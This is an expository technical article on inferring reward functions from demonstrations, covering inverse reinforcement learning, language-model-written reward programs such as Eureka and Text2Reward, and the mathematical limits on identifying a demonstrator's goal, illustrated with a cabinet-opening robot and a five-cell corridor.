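# Recovering reward functions from human demonstrations as code written by language models

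## Rewards, demonstrations and reward programs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. An engineer usually writes the reward function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers it from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another agent performing the task well. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write reward functions as short programs, at first from a sentence describing the task and some information about the environment. The two approaches can be combined by giving a language model demonstrations and having it write a reward program, which scores behaviour by the goal the demonstrator was pursuing and which a person can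 read, run and correct.

### A robot in front of a cabinet

Take a robot arm facing a closed cabinet. The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, such as the position of the gripper and how far the door has swung open. An action is a command to the motors for the next fraction of a second. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum

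$$G_r(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the reward is 1 on the step at which the door passes 60 degrees and 0 on every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A trajectory that opens the door at step 50 then has a return of about 0.61, one that takes 100 steps has 0.37, and one that never opens it has 0. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, "expected" because grippers slip and the same action does not always have the same result.

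States, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, reward, discount and starting conditions together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) write MDP\R for an MDP without the reward. Anyone who has only recordings of a task is working with an MDP\R.

The door reward above states the goal correctly and is close to useless for training. A robot that begins with random movements will hardly ever open a door, so almost every trajectory returns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to improve on. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards that guide learning towards the goal, a practice they call reward shaping. A first attempt, written as a reward program, might look like this:

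```python
def reward(gripper, handle, door_angle):
    near   = 0.1 if distance(gripper, handle) < 0.05 else 0.0
    opened = 1.0 if door_angle > 60 else 0.0
    return near + opened
```

This program contains a mistake if the episode ends when the door opens. Opening the door gives a single reward of 1, while keeping the gripper at the handle gives 0.1 on every step, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ adds up to nearly 10 over a long episode. A well-trained robot will therefore stay at the handle without opening the door.

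Mistakes of this kind are common. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were suboptimal. Trial and error is slow because each trial requires training a policy. The outcome also depends on the training algorithm and its settings, so a reward function that works with one choice can fail with another.

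### From copying actions to inferring goals

Many people can demonstrate a task, such as opening a cabinet in front of a camera, without being able to write a reward function for it. Sun and van der Schaar make the same point about agile locomotion and acrobatics, which are easier to demonstrate than to describe through rewards. The most direct way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to make the demonstrator's action in each recorded state as probable as possible. ALVINN, a 1988 driving system, learned from human drivers in this way.

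Errors can compound in cloning because the policy learns what to do only in states that the demonstrator visited. A small error takes it slightly outside those states, where it is more likely to err again. Suppose a clone errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ = 1% of the states on the demonstrator's path and the task takes $T$ = 100 steps. If one error did not make others more likely, we would expect about one mistake. But the best available bound for cloning, which Sun and van der Schaar take from earlier work by Ross and colleagues, grows with the square of the task's length. Up to a constant, it is $T^2\epsilon$, here 100, which allows a mistake at every step. With the DAgger procedure, the bound grows only as $T\epsilon$, but the expert must remain available to supply the right action in the states that the learner reaches.

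Cloning also doesn't produce an explicit description of the goal. The cloned policy encodes how one arm moved in front of one cabinet. If the hinges were on the other side, the recorded actions would be wrong, but a reward for an open door would still apply. Much of the appeal of IRL is that a correct reward can be reused in situations where the demonstrator's movements would fail.

The founding formulation comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and asked which reward functions are compatible with that. Write $J(\pi; r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy. A reward is compatible with the behaviour if

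$$J(\pi_E; r) \ge J(\pi; r) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

If the demonstrator opens a door, a reward for an open door passes this test, but a reward for standing still fails because a policy that never moves would collect more of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides by Oh, derives a local version of the condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. The immediate reward is then the same for every action, so it cancels from the comparison. The condition becomes that, in every state, the demonstrator's action must lead on average to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. With a finite number of states, these requirements are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, which standard solvers can handle.

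The same condition can serve as an objective to optimise:

$$\max_r \; \min_\pi \; \big( J(\pi_E; r) - J(\pi; r) \big).$$

The inner step of this objective holds the reward fixed and finds the rival policy that earns the most, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The outer step then changes the reward to make the comparison as favourable to the demonstrator as possible. Practical algorithms alternate between the two. Because a rival can copy the demonstrator, the demonstrator's return minus the best rival's can never exceed zero, and it equals zero only when the demonstrator's policy is optimal under $r$. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so the objective needs a further criterion to choose among them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, classifies Ng and Russell's criterion as a maximum-margin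 method, meaning that it prefers rewards under which the demonstrator's choices beat the alternatives by a wide gap.

For some purposes the ambiguity does no harm. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a policy that accumulates the same amount of every feature as the expert earns the same return whatever the weights are. This may be enough for someone who only needs the policy, but not for someone who wants to read the reward or reuse it elsewhere.

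Real demonstrators are also not optimal. They hesitate and overshoot, and under the strict inequality one clumsy recording is enough to rule out the reward they were in fact pursuing. In 2008 Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a probability in place of the inequality. In an environment without randomness, their model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return:

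$$P(\tau \mid r) = \frac{\exp G_r(\tau)}{Z(r)}, \qquad Z(r) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp G_r(\tau').$$

If only three trajectories are possible, with returns of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Among all distributions over trajectories whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations, the model's distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible to the data. Fitting the reward means maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, which amounts to maximising their average return minus $\log Z(r)$. The first term rises when the reward favours what the demonstrator did, and the second penalises rewards that give every trajectory a high return.

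The term $\log Z(r)$ equals the highest value of expected return plus entropy that any policy can reach. Maximum-entropy IRL, like the max-min objective, therefore compares the demonstrator with the best rival policy, but it adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the rival's score. It also shares the max-min objective's practical difficulty. Summing over every trajectory a robot arm might take is infeasible, so implementations for large problems estimate the term from the behaviour of a policy trained on the current reward. In environments with randomness, the plain formula can also credit lucky outcomes to the demonstrator's choices. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what has happened up to that point. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the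 time.

From 2016 onwards, methods built on classifiers made it practical to compare the demonstrator's behaviour with the learner's using neural networks. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward for training the learner to imitate the demonstrator. When training succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, so GAIL produces a good policy but no usable reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) structures the classifier so that one part of it can serve as a reward after training.

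That reward is a neural network with many parameters. If it rewards the robot for staying at the handle, as the small program above does, no one will find the fault by reading the network. Ma and colleagues object to IRL for this reason and because expert demonstrations are expensive to collect. They and others looked for a source of rewards that needed no demonstrations.

### Rewards written from text

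Language models can write code, and task descriptions are easy to produce. Some of the earliest work on using language models to provide rewards called the model at every step of training, which takes an enormous number of calls. Having the model write a reward function once, and then running that function, avoids these repeated calls.

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) use two prompts to GPT-4 to turn an instruction into a reward. The first, the Motion Descriptor, expands the instruction into a fuller description of the movement by completing a template. The second, the Reward Coder, translates that description into calls that set the parameters of reward terms engineers wrote beforehand. One term is the difference between the height of the robot's body and a desired height, and the model chooses the desired height and the term's weight.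 A planner then recomputes the robot's movements at every control step, so a user can see the result at once and correct it in words. On 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand, the system reliably handled 90%, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made robot skills. Because the model can't add new terms, it can only specify rewards for what the engineers foresaw.

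In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described the environment to GPT-4 as a compact set of Python classes and let it write the whole reward program, including shaping terms, rather than choose from preset options. Running each program and returning any error message to the model cut the share of faulty programs from about 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards matched or beat policies trained on expert-tuned rewards in both success rate and speed of learning. The model also wrote rewards for six locomotion behaviours that had no expert reward, including a backflip. The researchers judged success on these from video and reported rates of at least 94%. They also let users watch the trained robot and give feedback. In one case, the first program for making a four-legged robot lie down left it the wrong way up, and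 after one sentence of feedback the model wrote a new program that produced the right posture.

Eureka, published a month later, automated the revising. Ma and colleagues treat reward writing as a search problem with three given parts: an environment, a learning algorithm that turns any reward $R$ into a trained policy $\mathcal{A}(R)$, and a fitness function $F$ that scores how well a policy does the task. The aim is to find the program $R$ that maximizes $F(\mathcal{A}(R))$. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment's source code, without any reward code, and returns 16 candidate programs. The learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs, and $F$ scores the policy. The best candidate goes back into the prompt along with a "reward reflection", a text record of how each component of the reward, and $F$ itself, changed during training. If the record shows that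 a penalty term stayed flat throughout, the model can rescale or replace it. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations on the best program.

This is an evolutionary search in which a language model alters the candidates. Each environment gets five searches of five rounds each, for a total of 400 candidates and almost as many training runs. This is feasible because the simulator runs on graphics processors and is up to a thousand times faster than conventional ones.

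Across 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both the search and the reflection contributed. Drawing 32 programs at the start did worse than two rounds of 16, and replacing the reflection with the fitness score alone lowered the average result on one of the two benchmarks by 28.6%. Many of the winning programs correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and a few performed much better than those despite correlating negatively with them.

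The comparison favoured each side in a different way. The training settings had been tuned to the human rewards, which makes Eureka's results more impressive. But Eureka selected the programs that scored highest on $F$, the same metric used in the comparison, while the people who wrote the human rewards had no such automated search.

The fitness function $F$ matters more than the percentages for anyone who starts from demonstrations. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, $F$ is benchmark code that provides a ground-truth measure of whether the policy succeeded, and the search calls it hundreds of times. Someone who has only twenty recordings of a cabinet opening has no such function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may be unavailable in open-ended tasks, and that it may not match what people want even where it exists. In one experiment, they replaced it with written human comments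 while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The resulting policy ran slightly slower than the best one from the automatic search, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

### Text-driven reward writing in 2025 and 2026

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, which is meant to work without a supplied fitness function. Language models read a description of the robot and the task, propose performance measures, and write them as code. The system then ranks candidate reward functions by majority vote among three such evaluators. Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. On average, the final rewards from both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best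 of the ten LEARN-Opt runs beat the default on three tasks, including opening a cabinet, where Eureka failed almost completely.

In these trials, Eureka used a weaker model and half as many candidates per round as in the original experiments, so the trials do not overturn the earlier result. They do suggest that much of that result depends on generating many programs and reliably picking the best one. LEARN-Opt chose its own candidates within each run, but the researchers used their own metrics to identify the best of the ten runs. Without such metrics, a user would have had ten reward programs, most of them poor, and no sure way to tell which to keep.

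Other work has kept the fitness function and improved the search. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the erratic progress of earlier systems to rewriting the entire program each round, which discards parts that worked. MLREF keeps a pool of small named modules, each covering one aspect of the task, and builds the reward as a weighted sum of them. The weights combine the language model's judgement with the measured correlation between a module's output and task performance during training. If a round produces only failures, MLREF restores the previous pool. On 17 tasks, Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over strong baselines.

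Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, instead vary the instructions. They use one prompt to request unconventional rewards, another for cautious repairs to the current best program, and a third for combinations of two good programs. All three draw on a store of the five best programs so far. On six tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, R2E averages 2.49, where 1 is the level of the human-written reward, against 1.46 for Eureka with the same language model. Much of that gap comes from the cabinet-opening task, where the human-written reward scores only 0.12 out of 1, so R2E's perfect score counts as about eight times human level. Over the other five tasks, the averages calculated from their table are 1.36 for R2E and 1.13 for Eureka, a much smaller gap.

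Both systems rank their candidates by the benchmark's own measure of success. By 2026, a language model with a simulator and a trustworthy score could often produce a better reward than an expert's. Better search did not solve the separate problem of where to get that score when only a request or a recording is available.

### What was asked for and what was done

Even in benchmarks, the instruction can differ from what the metric measures. In the cabinet task that Cardenoso and Caarls used, the instruction is "Open the cabinet door", but their metric counts the steps on which a drawer is open far enough. Xie and colleagues describe a more consequential mismatch, in which a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, and a fitness function that measures only the door's angle gives them the same score, but pulling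 the edge is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. Their remedy is to have the user watch a video of the trained robot and add a remark about the handle, which works for omissions that someone notices in the video.

A recording of a person opening a cabinet shows the step that matters, the hand going to the handle. It may also show the person standing on the left, moving slowly and pushing a drawer shut on the way, and nothing in the recording marks which of these details belonged to the goal. Text describes what someone asked for, while behaviour shows what they did. A language model can contribute a general sense of what people care about when they open cabinets, and the demonstrations can provide evidence of what this person wanted, but neither comes with a fitness function. A method that combines them, such as GRACE, in which a language model writes the reward program from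 recorded trajectories, therefore has to build its measure of success from the recordings.

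## What a demonstration can settle about the goal

Different goals can lead to the same behavior, so any method that infers a reward function from recorded demonstrations faces ambiguity about the goal. More recordings remove some of this ambiguity. Resolving the rest depends on knowing how the demonstrator turns a goal into actions, which the recordings don't show. These limits are mathematical, so they apply whether the reward function is written as code or represented by a neural network.

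### Five rewards for one walk

Consider a corridor of five cells. The demonstrator starts in cell 1 and takes four steps to the right, to cell 5, where a red tile lies and the episode ends. The only actions are a step left and a step right, and a step left from cell 1 meets a wall and changes nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, at least five rewards make this walk optimal:

- *Reach cell 5* gives 1 on the step that enters cell 5 and 0 on every other step.
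- *Reach the red tile* gives 1 on any step that enters the cell with the tile.
- *Waste no steps* gives −1 on every step until the episode ends.
- A *shaped* version of *reach cell 5* gives 9, 8 and 7 on the first three steps of the walk and −29 on the last.
- The *zero reward* gives 0 on every step.

Under the first two rewards, the walk has a return of $0.9^3$, or 0.73, and any detour lowers it by delaying the reward. Under *waste no steps*, the return is −3.44, and a longer walk lowers it further. Under the zero reward, all walks are equally good, so this one is optimal too.

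The shaped version looks like a mistake, since it gives a heavy penalty for arriving. It is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action and the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where the episode ends. Here $\Phi$ is 0, 10, 20 and 30 in cells 1 to 4. Whatever a step adds for entering a cell, the next step subtracts for leaving it, and the factor $\gamma$ makes the two cancel exactly after discounting. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left at the end, which is the same for every policy. The shaped walk therefore also has a return of 0.73. In cell 4 the last step costs 29, but pacing between cells 3 and 4 for ever would cost 30.

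Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this result. Engineers use such shaping to add guidance safely. Suppose the position at the cabinet handle is given a potential of 0.1, replacing the reward of 0.1 per step that kept the robot there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving then gives 0.099 and each further step gives −0.001, so the discounted total for arriving and staying forever is zero. The same theorem is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward, because it implies that infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations.

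Some of the five rewards give different results when the corridor changes. In the first change, the tile moves to cell 3 while the episode still ends in cell 5. In the second, the tile is back in its original position, and a door that also ends the episode replaces the wall beside cell 1.

| Reward | Best behaviour with the tile in cell 3 | Best behaviour with a door beside cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
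| Reach cell 5 | Walk to cell 5 | Walk to cell 5 |
| Reach the red tile | Step on and off the tile for ever | Walk to cell 5 |
| Waste no steps | Walk to cell 5 | Leave by the door at once |
| Shaped | Walk to cell 5 | Walk to cell 5 |
| Zero | Anything | Anything |

Moving the tile also exposes a flaw in *reach the red tile*. The program gives a reward of 1 for every entry, so stepping on and off the tile repeatedly has a return of 4.74, compared with 0.9 for crossing it once. Nobody would have noticed this in the original corridor, because the episode ended on the tile.

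*Reach cell 5* and *waste no steps* are hard to tell apart. For a walk of $T$ steps, their returns are $0.9^{T-1}$ and $-10 + 10 \times 0.9^T$, and the second is nine times the first minus 10. Without the door, both rank every possible walk by its arrival time.

### What noise and new environments add

A demonstrator who sometimes errs gives away more than a perfect one. The usual model of such a person is Boltzmann rationality, in which

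$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. With $\beta = 10$ and the reward *reach cell 5*, the walker steps right with probability 0.67 in cell 1 and 0.87 in cell 4, where a wrong step loses more return. The frequency of errors is therefore evidence of how much return a wrong step loses. A walker with the zero reward would go left as often as right, so a few walks steadily to the right are strong evidence against that reward.

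Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible when one knows the demonstrator's whole policy. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, the policy determines the reward function except for potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of the same action. For a perfect demonstrator, many more reward functions remain possible, namely all those under which the same actions are best, by whatever margin.

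Cao and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a demonstrator who maximises return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their choices. For a known policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The function $v$ is the long-run value of each state to the demonstrator, and the policy does not constrain it at all. A count of unknowns shows why. Cells 1 to 4 with two actions each need eight reward numbers. The policy supplies one probability per cell, so four numbers stay free. Behaviour reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the place an action leads to, and one policy cannot split that sum.

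Demonstrations in a second environment can make it possible to identify the reward. If two demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in environments with different dynamics, subtracting one formula from the other removes the reward and leaves linear equations in the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that, when the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. For a learner who can choose the environments, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

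Two conditions limit the use of these theorems. First, the discount factors must be known, and for people they rarely are. In a toy domain with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found, for each pair of discount factors on a grid, a reward that fitted both experts, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. Second, the leftover constant is harmless only if the task never ends. Subtracting 1 from the zero reward at every step turns it into *waste no steps*, which makes the walker leave by the nearest door.

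The moved tile raises a different problem. If the state includes the tile's position, recordings made with the tile in cell 5 contain no states where it is elsewhere, and the theorems leave the reward in those states almost unconstrained. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learned reward is used in very different states, it depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning which answer the algorithm tends to pick when several fit the data equally well. A household robot that learns from recordings in one kitchen and works in another partly faces this problem. These results also assume unlimited data, whereas a single walk shows one action in each of four cells.

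### Which ambiguities do harm

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use. Training a policy for the same environment is the use that tolerates the most ambiguity, and even training on the shaped version of the reward, with its penalty of 29, produces the original walk.

A reward that fits the demonstrations is less reliable when the dynamics change. Suppose the floor of cell 3 is slippery, so that a step right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker where it was, and that *reach cell 5* gains an extra reward of −1 for getting across and 4 for slipping. The extra reward averages zero, so behaviour does not change and no demonstration can reveal it. On a worse floor, where the walker slips half the time, it averages 1.5 per attempt, and the best policy is to keep returning to cell 3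 and never finish. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can take any average value.

The ambiguity matters most when someone reads the reward to learn what the demonstrator wanted. The two programs, one giving 1 for arriving and the other −29, are equivalent for training, but they would lead a reader to contradictory conclusions about the goal.

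The inputs a reward program may read affect how much a demonstration can settle. The slippery-floor trick needs a reward that depends on the action's outcome, so a program that reads only the state and the action cannot express it. Restricting the reward to the state alone can also rule out shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that one noisy demonstrator then determines the reward up to a constant, if the environment has no randomness and its states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if a single step from some common state can lead to either, and chains of these links must join all the states. The corridor meets this condition because of its wall. From cell 1, one action leads to cell 2 and the other back to cell 1, which links the odd cells to the even ones. If every action changed the cell, reward could shift between odd and even cells without affecting behaviour.

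### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows how the demonstrator chooses. Real people do not follow any of the standard models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They count the inference as successful if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one.

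By this standard, the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality still gives the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action some of the time and, in each state, takes the best action most often. If the learned reward must also rank all policies correctly, Boltzmann rationality tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. The maximum causal entropy model falls between the other two.

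Random slips therefore cause little trouble, but if a person usually does something other than the best thing in some situation, the Boltzmann model treats that habit as the best action and builds it into the reward. A demonstrator who is still learning the task causes a similar problem. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that in gridworld experiments, inference was poor when the model treated a learning demonstrator's behaviour as already settled, especially early in the demonstration. Inference improved as the behaviour settled.

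None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate call the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, since researchers usually pick its value somewhat arbitrarily. In the corridor example, the shaping terms cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent trained on the shaped reward uses 0.8, each step in effect earns an extra tenth of the potential of the cell it enters, so entering cell 3 earns an extra 2 and entering cell 4 an extra 3. The best policy then moves back and forth between those cells and never collects the reward of 1 for arriving.

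Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong discount factor will give only slightly wrong policies, though their theorems do not cover that case. In the corridor, whether this holds depends on the size of the potentials. If the discount factor is off by 0.01 instead of 0.1, potentials ten times as large produce the same pacing, and the demonstrations do not limit how large the potentials can be. A method that prefers small or sparse rewards is safer. Skalse and Abate point out that the discount factor does not affect which policy is best if only a single transition can carry a reward. *Reach cell 5* is such a reward.

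### Inferring the goal and the errors together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to infer both a demonstrator's goal and their faults, even with a strong preference for simple explanations.

They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The planner $p$ turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, and $R$ is the reward. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's policy. They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ perfectly in every possible situation, so more observation cannot help.

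Without restrictions on the planner, every reward fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. The walker might hate cell 5 and be hopeless at avoiding it. The potential cost to an assistant who acts on a guess is large. Define the regret of a policy as the best possible return minus the return it achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, by which every policy has some reward that makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible:

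$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

This much is unsurprising, since no method can learn anything without some assumptions. The usual assumption is Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. Anyone who has a fitting pair can compute $\pi$ from it by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to this minimum:

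| Planner | Reward | The corridor walk under this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | The walker wants nothing and moves by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 otherwise | The walker likes each step right for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 otherwise | The walker dislikes each step right and always picks what it dislikes |

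Given $\pi$, each of the absurd pairs needs only a few more lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair needs more because it must specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such facts and a judgement about which choices were errors. A preference for simplicity would therefore select one of the absurd pairs.

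They present this last step as a conjecture, supported by arguments about how complicated human judgements of rationality are. A separate result does not depend on this conjecture. For any pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$, in which the planner minimises instead of maximising and the reward has the opposite sign, gives the same behaviour and has nearly the same length. So even if the true pair were the simplest, the pair with the opposite reward would be about as simple.

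Their poker example is a more realistic case of the opposite pair. Alice holds a full house and can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call. In practice we might watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but inferring her motives from that would still require assumptions about how she thinks.

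Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the absurd pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't either, because each absurd pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would rule out these three pairs but allow mixtures of them. They conclude that a method needs a normative assumption, meaning a belief that observation cannot supply about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

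Later work differs mainly in where it gets that assumption. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, try to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an early version, call it a promising first try. The method starts with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality and adapts it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This starting point acts as the normative assumption because it favours planners that roughly pursue their goals over planners that pursue the opposite. It will work badly for people whose biases are far from noisy rationality.

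*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) instead gets the assumption from demonstrations labelled with their goals. The paper's example is a person who always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although a route that starts eastwards is just as quick. When this person sets off east, a system that assumes optimal behaviour rates the grocery and the workplace as equally likely, while one that has seen earlier walks to each destination infers the workplace. GRAIL trains a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal and picks the goal whose policy best matches the first part of a new trajectory.

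On navigation tasks with systematically biased routes, GRAIL was nearly perfect, while a baseline that learns optimal behaviour for each goal stayed close to chance. With needless turns inserted into the trajectories, six candidate goals and 30% of each trajectory visible, the behaviour-cloning version of GRAIL reached an F1-score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.84, against 0.57 for the baseline. With two goals and 10% visible, the baseline scored slightly higher, at 0.83 against 0.80. These small, handcrafted tests show that biased demonstrations can be quite informative once someone has labelled each one with its goal. GRAIL chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it does not help when the goal itself is unknown, and it does not need to distinguish a walker who likes parks from one who crosses them out of habit.

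### Short programs and what a language model expects

Code does not fully escape these problems, although a short, readable program seems unlikely to fit behaviour by accident. A method that writes only the reward also fixes the planner in advance, usually by assuming that the demonstrator acts roughly as a well-trained agent would. This excludes the reflex walker and the walker who picks what it dislikes. But fixing the planner is itself a normative assumption, and it leads to the errors that Skalse and Abate describe when people systematically depart from it.

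Brevity does not settle the choice among the rewards that remain. The shortest reward program of all returns zero. Among those that do return something, these two are equally short, and the corridor walk is the best behaviour under both:

```python
def reward_a(cell, action, next_cell):
    return 1 if next_cell == 5 else 0

def reward_b(cell, action, next_cell):
    return -1 if action == "left" else 0
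```

In a mirrored corridor, where cell 5 lies to the left of the start, the first program leads to cell 5 and the second leads away from it. A preference for short programs still has some value in larger tasks, because a program that memorised a robot arm's recorded movements would be very long. But the preference does little to rule out a short program for the wrong goal.

A language model might supply the normative assumptions that a preference for brevity lacks. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions. Text is full of these judgements, and a model trained on it can reproduce many of them without anyone writing them down as rules. It would be unlikely to propose that a person crossing a room enjoys rightward steps for their own sake.

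Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the realistic pair is the shortest in some languages, though they set aside languages designed to make it so. A language model's probabilities play a similar role to such a language, since they make ordinary human goals shorter to express than strange ones. But these probabilities come from human writing, and nobody designed them to fit one demonstrator.

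Skalse and Abate offer some formal support. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards with probability $1 - \delta$, and the learner chooses from that set whenever a member fits the demonstrations. If the model of the demonstrator is robust within the set, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Expectations about human goals could define such a set. They can also be used more narrowly, as in Masked IRL, where a language model indicates which parts of the state matter.

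However, the guarantee depends on $\delta$, which the theory gives no way to estimate for a language model. People's judgements of motive also vary more than the argument allows. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their own values. A language model's expectations will describe a typical person, but the demonstrator may have pushed the drawer shut on the way to the cabinet for a reason of their own, which those expectations will tend to discard.

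Using text as a source of normative assumptions requires assuming that what people write about their aims is broadly sincere and correct. Writing is something people do, so in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms it is part of the policy $\pi$, like the rest of their behavior. The assumption is reasonable for opening cabinets but more doubtful for goals that people misdescribe.

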